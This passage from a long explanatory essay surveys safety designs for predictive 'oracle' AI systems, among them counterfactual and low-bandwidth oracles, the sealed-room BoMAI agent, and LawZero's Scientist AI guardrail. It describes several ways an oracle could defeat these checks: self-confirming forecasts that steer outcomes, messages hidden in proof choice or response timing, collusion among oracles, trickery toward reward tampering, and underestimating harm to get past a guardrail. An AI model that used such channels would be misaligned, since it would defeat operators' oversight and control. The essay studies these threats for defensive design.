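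*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, posted in June 2020, announced that Wei Dai had won the $350 prize for counterfactual questions. Armstrong thought the best entries used the oracle to predict what people would have achieved by doing some difficult work themselves. In Dai's entry, for example, the oracle could predict the most highly rated posts on a research forum in some future period. Researchers would then get the ideas early, and in an erased case the forum would produce the real posts to compare with the prediction. Dai conceded that the program measuring similarity might be open to attack, in which case a simpler measure would be necessary.

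Splitting a complicated question into subquestions can leave the oracle with little feedback. In Evan Hubinger's entry, a person would answer a question with the oracle's help on subquestions, and the oracle would learn to predict the person's answer. Wei Dai worried that the oracle might slant its answers to the subquestions to make the main answer easier to predict. Hubinger considered rewarding the oracle only when the draw erased its answers to all the subquestions too, but acknowledged that rewards would then be very rare. With independent draws at 1%, the oracle would be scored on a question with two subquestions once in a million attempts. People would also have to do all the work themselves in those cases, which Wei Dai thought would be impossible for a large tree of questions.

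The entries on crime and disasters came with a warning that an oracle has no incentive to predict an event that would destroy it or its scorer, because it would receive no reward. It could forecast ordinary floods and burglaries well for years, giving its users a false sense of security, and still not warn them of such a catastrophe.

A participant called cousin_it won $150 for finding a different flaw. Suppose people ask the oracle to predict the message they would most like to have received from a week in the future. If a hostile AI would take over during a week without the oracle's help, the oracle might accurately predict that AI's message, and people would read it in the present. If the periods covered by different predictions overlap, the message can pass back from one prediction to the next, perhaps from decades ahead. Limiting each forecast to a single number leaves much less room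 for such a message.

The proposed remedy was to stop using all oracles for N days whenever an oracle that predicts N days ahead has an erasure. Under this rule, the oracle with 10 erasures a day and a 90-day wait would shut down on its first day and could then complete only about four erasure events a year. If each event covered a batch of 25,000 questions, four events would still produce 100,000 scores a year, but nobody could use an oracle during each 90-day wait.

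### Training on events that have already happened

Developers of forecasting models have mostly avoided the wait by using events whose outcomes are already known. A language model learns from text up to a certain date, so it doesn't know about later events. Chandak and colleagues thought that waiting for new events would provide feedback too slowly, so they had language models write about 745,000 questions from 248,321 news articles. About 60% failed the first check, most often because the article did not clearly settle the answer. After all the filters, 52,183 remained.

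They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters, adding 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The model gave an answer and the probability that it was correct. Its reward on the open-ended questions combined a point for a correct answer with a Brier score, the squared-error rule applied to probabilities. When trained with the Brier score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding the point for correct answers reduced this to about 4%. Since the point doesn't depend on the stated probability, the model still scores best on average by giving its honest probability. On 302 later questions, the trained model had a better Brier score than an open model about 15 times its size.

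In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events and prices serve as probabilities. They showed it the questions in date order, and each only once because repetition taught it the outcomes themselves. In a second experiment they added 100,000 automatically generated questions. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven forecasts from the best model had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

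Experiments by Turtel and colleagues also show that training can fail to reward honesty even when it uses a proper scoring rule. A common training method called GRPO samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The standard version then divides the difference by the spread of the group's rewards. When they trained a model this way without safeguards, 39% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share fell to 8%.

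Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, explain why. Let q(k) be the true probability of outcome k, and σₖ the spread of the rewards when that outcome occurs. Given a large enough group of answers, the division makes training aim for probabilities proportional to

q(k) / (σₖ + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the true probability of an event is 80% and the model's forecasts cluster closely around it. Under squared error, the rewards are four times as spread out when the event fails to happen as when it happens. The failures therefore count for too little, and the formula gives a target of about 94%. The oracle designs assume that the best-scoring answer is the one training will favour, but here a routine technical step rewards overconfidence.

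Ye and colleagues left out the division and also got more feedback from each event by having a model forecast it on several dates before the outcome was known. This turned 1,028 Polymarket events into 3,965 training tasks. Training improved the model's Brier score on later events from 0.731 to 0.626, compared with 0.668 for a version trained on one date per event. This score adds the errors for every possible outcome, so it isn't comparable with the figures from Turtel and colleagues. A counterfactual oracle could use the same technique if every forecast about an erased question stayed hidden. Ten erased questions a day would then give nearly 40 scored forecasts, but only ten independent outcomes.

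*Future-as-Label* (2026) describes a similar saving, sampling four forecasts for each event and giving each a logarithmic score. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a model on more than 2,100 Polymarket questions and let it search the web during training, with filters to exclude later information. The model scored 0.254 on 265 questions, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, a difference too small to mean much. If the scale is the one Turtel and colleagues use, always answering 50% would have done slightly better than either.

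*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) comes closest to learning from live events. The developers wrote questions before the events resolved, and mostly avoided a long wait by giving the generated questions a horizon of three to seven days. The reinforcement learning used only 680 questions.

These numbers make the 27-year estimate look less discouraging. The table shows how long an oracle with 10 erasures a day would need to collect as many questions as each project used, not counting the first wait.

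| Project | Training questions or events | Time at 10 erasures a day |
|---|---|---|
| *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, reinforcement learning only | 680 | 68 days |
| Ye and colleagues | 1,028 | 103 days |
| *Do Your Own Research* | 2,100 | 7 months |
| Turtel and colleagues, first experiment | 10,000 | 33 months |
| Chandak and colleagues, news questions only | 52,183 | 14 years |
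| Turtel and colleagues, second experiment | 110,000 | 30 years |

A few months of erased answers could therefore noticeably improve a forecaster. However, all of these projects started with a language model that already had broad abilities and whatever habits it had picked up from human text and earlier training. They measured improvements in forecasting, which may take far fewer examples than removing a rare tendency to manipulate.

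### Does training on the past keep the oracle safe?

Developers can score a first version of an oracle on its forecasts of past events instead of using erasure. Those events were over before the model made its forecasts, so it could not improve its score by influencing anyone. Developers also do not need to withhold answers or wait for outcomes.

Past events don't provide the protection of the random draw, though. A model may be able to distinguish old questions from live ones by their dates or accompanying news articles, so good behaviour on old questions doesn't formally guarantee good behaviour on live ones. Rubi and Johannes argue that historical data cannot distinguish an oracle that ignores its influence from one that exploits it, and their argument applies fully here. They add that an oracle whose predictions account for people reading an oracle's forecast might not identify that forecast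 as its own. It would then predict the effects of publication without treating them as something it could control.

A more immediate problem arises when developers update the model. Chandak and colleagues note that a fixed set of questions loses value as newer models come out, because the events are already in the past for those models. Developers then collect more recent events, some of which will have happened after people read the oracle's forecasts. The next version learns from outcomes that those forecasts influenced, and its own forecasts can gradually become self-confirming. The oracle could therefore lose its counterfactual property even if the training program stays the same.

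Scoring live answers would be worse. Suppose the model produces two forecasts, 6 and 9, for the fictional company with an undisturbed profit of 6, and the developers publish the 9. The profit becomes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 9 = 9.6. Training then favours the forecast of 9, which missed by 0.6, over the forecast of 6, which missed by 3.6 but would have been correct if neither had been published. The reward formulas that Turtel, Chandak, Ye and their colleagues use depend on the forecast and the outcome, but not on whether anyone read the forecast. These formulas are harmless when applied to past events, but they would reward the model for influencing the outcome if a company applied them to published forecasts.

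Paul Christiano was less worried about learning from published answers. In the discussion under *Contest*, he suggested using all the data, not only the erased cases, which would give 100 times as many scores at a 1% erasure rate. Developers normally gather data first, then look for the model that fits it best. Earlier versions made the forecasts that people read, so a candidate model gets no credit for influencing the outcomes in that data. Christiano accepted that repeating this process leads to self-confirming forecasts, but asked why that would be bad. He has a point about the incentive, because fitting a model to old outcomes differs from rewarding each published answer for the outcome it helped cause. But the result still matters, as the self-confirming forecast of a bank run shows.

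Developers could keep the counterfactual property by training only on events that no one had read a forecast about. If the oracle were widely used, this would exclude many of the events that matter most to its users. The simplest way to keep some of them would be to hide a random share of the oracle's answers. Developers can therefore postpone erasure by training on past events, but if the oracle succeeds, they would eventually need erasure to train its successors.

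Erasure may also be more practical as a check than as the main source of training feedback. Turtel and colleagues measured their model's average Brier score to within about 0.013 with 1,265 test questions. An oracle with 10 erasures a day would collect that many in about four months, plus the wait for the last outcomes. Its operators could then see whether it was as accurate on live questions as on old ones, although a sample of that size would probably include no manipulative messages if they appeared only once in 10,000 answers.

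## Limiting what an oracle can say

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed the low-bandwidth oracle alongside the counterfactual one. It is scored on answers that people read, so it gets plenty of feedback, but it can also raise its score by influencing its readers. The design tries to make that influence harmless by allowing the oracle very few possible answers.

### A list of permitted answers

Before asking a question, the operators write a list of permitted answers and leave out anything that might lead someone to release the system. The oracle picks one answer and can't add to the list or explain its choice. If escaping would earn the oracle the highest reward, it still can't send the message that would get it released, because that message isn't on the list. Its best option is the listed answer that scores highest.

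The list and the reward together define the question. Suppose L is a list of companies and the operators want to know whose shares will do best over the next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the chosen company's final place in the ranking. First place earns 1 and last place earns 0. With 32 companies, second place earns about 0.97. The reward doesn't have to be a formula, because people can also judge the result by their own standards afterwards. This lets operators ask about things they can recognise but not define, although it also rewards the oracle for understanding its judges.

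As with the counterfactual oracle, the reward must be episodic, covering only the current question. Otherwise the oracle could give a series of answers that are each safe alone but dangerous together. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* also recommends resetting the system after each run, which prevents some long-term plans. Resetting erases the oracle's memory of a plan but doesn't change its goals, so an oracle that still had long-term goals might work out the same plan again on each run.

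### Questions that publication does not spoil

Since people always read the answer, the safest questions are those whose outcome doesn't depend on it. Armstrong and O'Rourke also allow questions that are "top answer preserving", which means that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle says anything. They include a blank answer, ∅, in the list and state the condition as

argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′))

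Here argmax selects the listed answer o′ with the highest expected reward. The left side uses the expected reward for each answer if the oracle stayed silent, and the right side uses the expected reward if the oracle gave that answer. When the two sides are equal, the low-bandwidth oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual oracle.

Suppose the shares of companies A, B and C would rise by 4%, 3% and 1% if the oracle said nothing. If a recommendation adds half a percentage point to any company's rise, naming B increases its rise only to 3.5%. A is still the best answer, so the question is top answer preserving. Now suppose C is a small company and a recommendation would add 10 points to its rise. Naming C would almost guarantee that it came first, whereas naming A would leave A only 1.5 points ahead of B, a lead that an ordinary week's trading could reverse. The oracle scores best by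 naming C, which would otherwise have come last. To avoid such questions, the operators have to predict how people will react to every answer on the list.

*Contest* accepts that these answers can be self-confirming but argues that a short list limits the damage. A commenter described a case where the damage could still be severe. If the oracle is choosing from a list of actions, and one of them would stop a hostile AI that is about to emerge, it might recommend a different action because the hostile AI could then give the oracle the maximum reward.

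### The shortest harmful message

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest letting an oracle give more general answers by estimating K, the length of the shortest harmful message, and permitting only messages shorter than that. They think it "highly unlikely" that a simple yes or no would get an oracle released. That seems reasonable, but it is a judgement, and they offer no way to measure K.

A safe list requires a lower limit on K, but experiments could only establish an upper limit. If somebody finds a harmful message of 40 bits, K is at most 40. (A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options.) If a thousand attempts to write a harmful 20-bit message fail, K might still be 20 or less, because a more capable author might have succeeded or a different reader might have given in. Yudkowsky's games with human gatekeepers don't help much either, since the players had whole conversations.

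Length may also be the wrong thing to measure. A "yes" carries one bit, but a false "yes" to "Is this vaccine safe for everyone?" could kill many people. The question supplies most of the meaning, and people have already decided how they will act on the answer. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* also accepts that an oracle with a narrow channel can still steer human development through its answers. K therefore makes some sense for messages that would persuade a gatekeeper to release the system, but very little for bad advice.

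Even for persuasion, the limit has to cover everything the oracle communicates. Restricting answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" would make an attack take considerably longer, according to the same paper, but each further question gives the oracle another chance to pass on part of a secret message. Response times can also carry information, so operators would need to release answers on a fixed schedule.

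### What short answers cost the user

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible answers. Five bits allow 32 answers, and ten bits allow 1,024. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that printed English carries between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. A 300-word reply has about 1,800 characters, so it contains roughly 1,100 to 2,300 bits. The table uses one bit per character.

| Form of answer | Possible answers | Bits |
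|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 3 | 1.6 |
| A short list | 32 | 5 |
| A probability to three figures | about 1,000 | 10 |
| One project out of a million | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| A 300-word reply in ordinary English | about 10⁵⁴² | 1,800 |

An oracle limited to five bits per answer would need 360 answers to convey as much as one such reply, which carries about 1,800 bits by Shannon's estimate for ordinary prose. The reply could carry more if the oracle chose unusual wording.

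People also have to check the list. At one minute per sentence, checking 1,024 sentences takes 17 hours, and checking the roughly one million that 20 bits allow takes two years without a break. Lists of names or numbers are much easier to check, which is one reason they suit this design better than lists of advice.

The greater drawback is that the oracle can only choose among answers somebody has already thought of. A doctor might give it a list of 32 diagnoses and learn which fits a patient best. If the correct diagnosis isn't on the list, the oracle can't name it, and it can't ask about another symptom or explain its choice. *Contest* acknowledges that users can't ask whatever they like or have a long discussion to clarify terms, which are two of the main things people do with chat assistants.

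### Combining several limited oracles

Suppose the operators trust messages of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the other five. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the two might collude. Each half comes from a safe list of 32, but together the halves can form any of 1,024 messages, some of which may be dangerous. The oracles may not need to communicate to collude. If each can predict what the other will say, each can supply its part of a message that gets both released.

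This danger disappears if the operators can check the first half of the answer, reward the oracle that gave it and shut that oracle down before asking another oracle for the rest. For example, if one of 1,024 components spread evenly over 32 cabinets is faulty, one oracle can name a cabinet and technicians can test whether the fault is inside before another oracle names the component. The method fails for a ten-bit lock code, because half the code does not open the lock and so nobody can score it. It also fails for many forecasts. An oracle could say which group of 32 companies contains this year's best performer, but nobody could check that until the year was over, when the rest of the answer would be useless.

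*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests another way to use several oracles, which is to ask them all the same question and prevent them from communicating. If the oracles have different motives, they are unlikely to invent the same lie, so telling the truth may be their safest option. This check is weaker when the oracles choose from a short list of answers. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two oracles that both lie will always agree. With 1,024 possible answers, two oracles that each picked a wrong answer at random would agree about once in a thousand questions.

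### Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

An oracle's answers can safely be longer if people can check them without trusting the oracle. The clearest example is a formal proof, which derives a statement from axioms in steps so small that a program can check each one. Sarma and Hay note that checking a proof often takes much less computation than finding it. An oracle could search for months and produce a proof that no person could follow, and a simple program could still check it and would reject any invalid proof, however persuasive.

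The checking program has to be sound, and Sarma and Hay show that computer algebra systems are not reliable enough. A typical system gives the integral of xⁿ as xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1), which is undefined when n = −1, where the correct result is ln x. In another example, a system simplifies a fraction before solving an equation and reports 1 as a solution, although the equation's left side is undefined at 1. A capable oracle might exploit errors like these to get a false result accepted.

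Sarma and Hay discuss HOLCAS, which runs computer algebra inside a proof assistant, a program that verifies every step from the axioms. This makes the algebra as trustworthy as the proof assistant, but it would require redoing the hundreds of person-years of work that went into existing computer algebra systems. It would take less work to flag the steps of a proof that rely on computer algebra and place less trust in them. Neither measure makes formal proofs easier to construct, and Sarma and Hay note that constructing one with a proof assistant is often harder than doing very rigorous pure mathematics.

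Even a valid proof can contain a hidden message, because most theorems have many proofs and the oracle chooses which one to give. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), Paul Christiano proposed sending the proof to a filter that reports only whether the oracle found one. The user learns that the theorem is true, and the oracle transmits a single bit.

Christiano also described how to recover a full proof through the filter, using a new system for each question. The user asks whether there is a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until a system finds one. The user then asks whether a proof of that length begins with 0 or 1, and asks about each following digit in turn until the proof is complete. The result is the shortest proof the systems could find, or the first in alphabetical order if several are equally short. An oracle that cooperates fully therefore cannot hide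 a message in its choice of proof.

No oracle can make the filter report success without supplying a real proof, but an oracle can withhold a proof it has found. If several oracles coordinated which proofs they withheld, they could steer the user to a proof of their choosing, so the scheme relies on each oracle caring more about its own success than about anything the others could offer it. The procedure is also slow. A proof ten million digits long would take at least 20 million questions, or 38 years at one question a minute.

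Some questions outside mathematics have answers that are easy to check. *The NP genie*, a post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, lists examples such as where to find the wreck of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 or intact dinosaur DNA. (NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.) The question about the aircraft would suit a low-bandwidth oracle well. If the operators divided the seabed into a million squares, the oracle would need only 20 bits to name one, its answer could not change where the wreck is, and a false answer would waste a voyage. Far more often, people want advice that is harder to check, such as whether a medicine will cause harm in 20 years.

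### Choosing among research projects

Sometimes people can check an answer only by paying to try it. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider funders who want to know which research project on a list is most likely to succeed. If the funders support only the oracle's choice, they have nothing to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose that the funders also support a second project, chosen at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its own choice does. Unlike the counterfactual version of this question, the low-bandwidth version always produces a score, because the funders always support the project the oracle named.

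The exact reward affects which project the oracle recommends. In *Contest*, the oracle is rewarded if its team beats the random one, however narrowly. Suppose one solid project would beat 70% of the others, while another has a 50% chance of a breakthrough that beats everything and a 50% chance of complete failure. This oracle would recommend the solid project, but one rewarded according to the margin would recommend the risky project if the breakthrough would be valuable enough.

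The funders can judge the projects by their own opinion, which makes the method useful for goals that nobody can define precisely. But the oracle is then rewarded for picking the team that will most impress the judges, and judges who know which project it chose may favour that project. Hiding the oracle's choice from the judges and both teams would remove some of this bias, but the method would still require paying for a second project and waiting a long time for each score.

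### A sealed room instead of a short list

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a design that allows longer answers and instead restricts when the system can affect the outside world. The design, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is a reinforcement learning agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The operator reads its text, types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the agent receives zero reward for every remaining step.

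BoMAI tries to maximise its reward only for the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through an operator who has left the room. By then it has received all the reward it can get for that episode, so gaining power outside would not increase that reward.

This argument works only if BoMAI believes it, and BoMAI has to learn how the world works from experience. Cohen and colleagues point out that it might conclude that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, not the number the operator typed. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit its experience equally well. If BoMAI settled on the first, it could try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later alter the memory.

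To discourage the dangerous belief, BoMAI gives each possible model of the world an initial weight proportional to βˡ, where l is the amount of memory the model needs to predict events during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, each additional unit of memory halves the weight. A model in which outside events influence the current reward has to track the outside world while the door is shut, which should take extra memory. A strong enough penalty should rule out such a model.

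Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the long run, BoMAI earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes so that it can learn. They also prove that the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches one as β approaches zero.

The safety proof assumes that accurate harmful models need more memory. Cohen and colleagues support this with a public leaderboard of reinforcement-learning agents, on which the better-performing agents used more memory in larger environments. That is weak evidence for a claim about models of the whole world. The proof also assumes that the computer stays free of tampering, and the design requires that no information leaves the room while the door is shut. Nothing guarantees how BoMAI will behave early on, though Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn quickly that opening the door ends its rewards.

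Nobody could run BoMAI as described. The proofs assume that the true model of the world is among those BoMAI considers, so it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues call it "wildly intractable", and a later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), still describes it as impractical. Developers could put an ordinary neural network in the room, but the proofs wouldn't apply to it.

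The room would be a serious obstacle to a product. A service that handled a million one-hour conversations a day would need more than 40,000 sealed rooms in constant use. The operator also has to give the reward before leaving, so the reward can't depend on whether a forecast or a piece of medical advice turns out to be right. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that BoMAI therefore has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can tell. They suggest asking it in a later episode for the best argument against its own proposal. For mathematics, a proof checker inside the room would solve the problem.

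### Could a program screen the answers?

Operators could allow much longer answers if a program could reliably detect the harmful ones. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that no program can do this perfectly for a superintelligent machine. The argument relies on the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve it.

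No checker can determine, for every program, whether it would harm people. Suppose one could. For any program T, someone could build a new program that runs T and then does something harmful if T stops. The new program would harm people only if T stops, so checking it would show whether T stops, which no program can determine in every case.

The proof rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, but a useful checker could block everything it can't show to be harmless. This would stop some harmless programs but let no harmful ones through. Alfonseca and colleagues don't count this as containment, because their definition also requires the control to allow every harmless action. A low-bandwidth oracle uses this cautious approach, since it blocks every answer that isn't on the list without analysing the program that chose it. Its operators still can't be sure that the listed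 answers are harmless once people act on them, but that is because people and events are hard to predict, which has little to do with the halting problem.

Alfonseca and colleagues recognise that engineers can prove useful properties of restricted kinds of programs, as they do for train scheduling. They argue that the same restrictions would prevent a superintelligence from helping with problems such as epidemics and climate change. They also note that people feel safe using their phones every day without any proof that an app won't start a nuclear war. They accept that computability theory can't answer whether a superintelligence would deserve similar confidence.

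## Scientist AI: training a predictor that gains nothing from outcomes

Scientist AI, LawZero's design, also screens answers before anyone reads them, but its safety argument depends mainly on how developers train the system that produces the answers. A search found no other funded programme that comes close to an oracle. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to CAD 300 million.

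The 2025 proposal set out the general idea. LawZero's non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI*, describes two interacting parts: an estimator that gives probabilities and a generator that explores hypotheses about the world. The summary in LawZero's *Research* describes a design that limits two components of agency, the means to act and the pursuit of goals, while aiming for the third, intelligence. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues formalized the idea with definitions, requirements and a theorem.

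### Separating claims from facts

An ordinary language model learns to imitate its training text, including any popular falsehoods and any characters who scheme to avoid being switched off. Bengio and colleagues want their central component, the Predictor, to learn from human text without imitating it, so they first have a program rewrite the text, a step they call contextualization.

Every record in the rewritten data takes one of two forms. A factual record gives a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records what a particular source said, where and when. For example, one record states only that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards at 9.8 m/s². The Predictor must separately estimate the probability that this claim is true.

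Statisticians call such an unobserved quantity a latent variable. Whenever a record reports that somebody claimed X, the training procedure must include "X is true" among the possible explanations. If a hundred laboratories report that a compound has some property, one fact can explain all hundred records. Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough data, facts will usually explain many records in this way. The assumption seems safer for laboratory measurements than for rumours, where a hundred people may repeat a claim because they heard it from the same source. The Predictor could discount the repetition only if the data showed who had copied whom.

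The paper specifies what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm, and the published examples suggest that the boundary between facts and communication acts will be hard to draw. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, yet their communication acts include scientific theories that people communicate. The Predictor will treat some mistakes as established facts if the program labels too many statements as factual, and will have few direct examples of facts if it labels too few. Bengio and colleagues expect occasional errors and propose checks on the data and, where safety is at stake, more cautious answers.

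### From a statement to a probability

LawZero illustrates the rest of the process with a toy query. A user enters a statement that three steps, X, Y and Z, would yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% probability that the statement is true.

In training, the Predictor learns to approximate

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here y is the statement, x is its context and Dₙ is a fixed dataset of n records. P₀ is the prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing the data, and Pₙ is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities updated on the data. The prior covers a huge range of possible causal models of the world and might, for example, favour those with short descriptions. The training error, J, is zero only if the Predictor matches Pₙ on every question.

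A language model also computes probabilities, but they are for which words come next, so it can give a widely repeated falsehood a high probability. The Predictor is supposed to give the probability that the statement is true. Bengio and colleagues would not start from an existing language model, though they say experiments with one could provide evidence about the method. They argue that the Predictor could in principle match language models' abilities with the same data and computing power, because next-word probabilities can be recovered from its answers. They have not tested whether current training methods would achieve this.

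The Predictor can answer directly or with help from the Explainer, a trained generator that proposes statements relevant to the question. For the toxin query, the Explainer might propose "the ingredients are pure enough". The Predictor then estimates how likely this is, and how likely the user is to succeed in either case. The probabilities should satisfy the law of total probability:

P(y) = Σ P(z) · P(y | z)

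where the sum covers every possibility z. Suppose the ingredients have a 60% chance of being pure enough, and the user has an 80% chance of success if they are and 10% if they aren't. The sum is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 52%, while the direct answer was 55%. Training penalises such inconsistencies.

In use, the Explainer can propose several sets of hypotheses, and the system averages the results. The system can also show the hypotheses to the user, like a mathematician's sketch of a proof. The Explainer only suggests what to consider, and the Predictor supplies all the probabilities. An argument that sounds good but doesn't support its conclusion should therefore show up as an inconsistency between the direct and indirect answers. However, the two answers can also agree because the Predictor made the same mistake in both.

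### Releasing or withholding the answer

The Predictor's 55% goes first to the Scaffold, a program that decides what to release. Before releasing the number, the Scaffold asks the Predictor how likely a harmful event H would be if it released the answer, and how likely H would be if it released nothing. The system's designers have to define H in advance. The increase in risk is

Δ = max(0, logit Q(H | c, release q) − logit Q(H | c, release nothing))

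Q is the Predictor's estimate, q is the answer, c is the context, and logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)) converts a probability to log-odds. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the guardrail replaces the answer with the symbol "noprediction".

In LawZero's example, the Predictor estimates a 30% chance of harm if the Scaffold releases the answer, and the user gets "noprediction". LawZero calls 30% clearly too high for a deadly toxin but gives neither the threshold nor the chance of harm without the answer, and the formula requires both. If the chance without the answer were 1%, releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by about 3.7. If the chance were 29%, because the user would probably go ahead anyway, the increase would be only 0.05, and the answer would pass all but a very strict threshold.

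The comparison also assumes that withholding an answer is safe. But someone who asks whether two medicines are dangerous together may be harmed if the system doesn't answer. Bengio and colleagues accept that such cases need a separate analysis.

Small risks can also add up. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and each of 100 answers increases the log-odds of harm by 0.09. The guardrail would release them all, and if the increases add, the chance of harm would rise from one in a million to almost 1%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit, A_safe, on the extra risk from everything the system releases. They suggest that operators could divide this budget among the answers, but don't specify how.

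H is also difficult to define. Bengio and colleagues say a definition that withstood optimization pressure would arguably already solve the alignment problem. They don't think their design needs a perfect definition, because developers use H only in the guardrail and to analyse the system, not as a training goal.

### Predicting the effects of its own answers

To estimate harm, the Predictor must forecast the effects of its own answers. Suppose a newspaper prints a forecast that a bank has a 90% chance of a run. For a reader who only observes the forecast, it is evidence that the bank was already in trouble. If the newspaper had picked the number by rolling dice, the forecast would not be evidence about the bank's past, but it might still frighten depositors into withdrawing their money. Statisticians call this second case an intervention and write it with the operator "do".

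Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to treat released answers as interventions. If Q̃ is the answer that the Scaffold releases, setting it to q may change the Predictor's estimates of future events but not of past ones. A released answer remains accurate after publication if

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃ = q))

This is the fixed point from performative prediction. The bank example has several fixed points, and the Scaffold could select 10% as the least harmful. If there is no fixed point, the Scaffold can release the answer that comes closest to being one. In the Covid example, where officials order distancing whenever the forecast exceeds 50%, the closest answer is 50%. That answer is still wrong by 50 percentage points, because officials then don't order distancing and many cases are certain to occur.

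Operators could get a more useful answer by asking the Predictor what would happen if the Scaffold released nothing. This is the same question operators would ask a counterfactual oracle, and the Predictor can answer it without operators hiding any real answers. But, as with Holtman's oracle, nobody could check the result unless operators did hide some answers.

Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching the Predictor about interventions by training it on statements that use the "do" notation and on toy situations in which predictions affect outcomes. They also require future events to follow the same causal mechanisms as past events. That is reasonable for physics, but people may respond differently to forecasts once a powerful predictor is widely used.

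Selecting the 10% forecast steers depositors away from a run. Bengio and colleagues want the Scaffold, not the Predictor, to make such choices, using explicit rules that people can audit. An outsider checking whether a finished product steers events would therefore have to examine both the Scaffold's rules and the Predictor's training.

### Training without rewarding consequences

Consequence-invariance requires that training never reward a model for the effects of its answers. This is meant to remove the incentive to make forecasts come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup, predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game.

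Training on user approval breaks this rule, because a user's rating is a consequence of the answer. The Predictor's score depends only on the prior and a dataset that developers fixed before training, so users' reactions can't change it.

Consequence-invariance applies to choosing between versions of a model as well as to the reward. Developers often save several versions during training and release the best. They may not choose one by how accurate its answers prove after release, because a version that made its own forecasts come true would have an advantage. They may add later events to the dataset for a future version if they treat those events as ordinary records. A company would have to give up some familiar ways of improving a product, such as keeping whichever version its customers prefer.

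Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition, based on swapping possible futures that the prior treats alike. They illustrate it with a point that moves one step left or right along a number line. If the published probability of a step to the right is between 25% and 75%, it becomes the true probability, so any forecast in that range is accurate. A forecaster with the goal of moving the point to +5 could announce 75% whenever the point was to the left of +5 and 25% whenever it was to the right. Its forecasts would all be accurate, so a test of accuracy would not reveal this goal.

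In this example, swapping left and right doesn't change the prior, so a consequence-invariant Predictor must give mirror-image forecasts. If it gives a forecast of 75% at +3, it must give 25% at −3, and that 25% forecast pushes the point away from +5. The Predictor therefore can't steer towards +5 from every position. It could still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. They add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has.

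They prove that the exact posterior Pₙ is consequence-invariant. A partly trained Predictor usually won't be, because its errors will be uneven, so they instead require the training process to treat two Predictors alike if the two differ only by such a swap. They concede that this is hard to certify from a system's behaviour, and that exactly how the mathematical definition relates to the plain rule needs more work.

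### The probability of training a dangerous Predictor

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so a Predictor that consistently underestimated harm could get past it. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would increase the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. Their main theorem limits the probability that training has produced such a Predictor at any step t:

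Pr(Qₜ is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The definitions of R_shell and C_bad group all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training error, so that the Predictors in a band are about equally far from the honest posterior. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are still random. C_bad is an upper bound on the factor by which training can increase the fraction of dangerous Predictors in a band. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

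The proof is short. Within each band, the fraction of Predictors that are dangerous is at most R_shell before training, and training multiplies that fraction by at most C_bad. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it is also at most C_bad × R_shell. It is harder to show that C_bad and R_shell are small.

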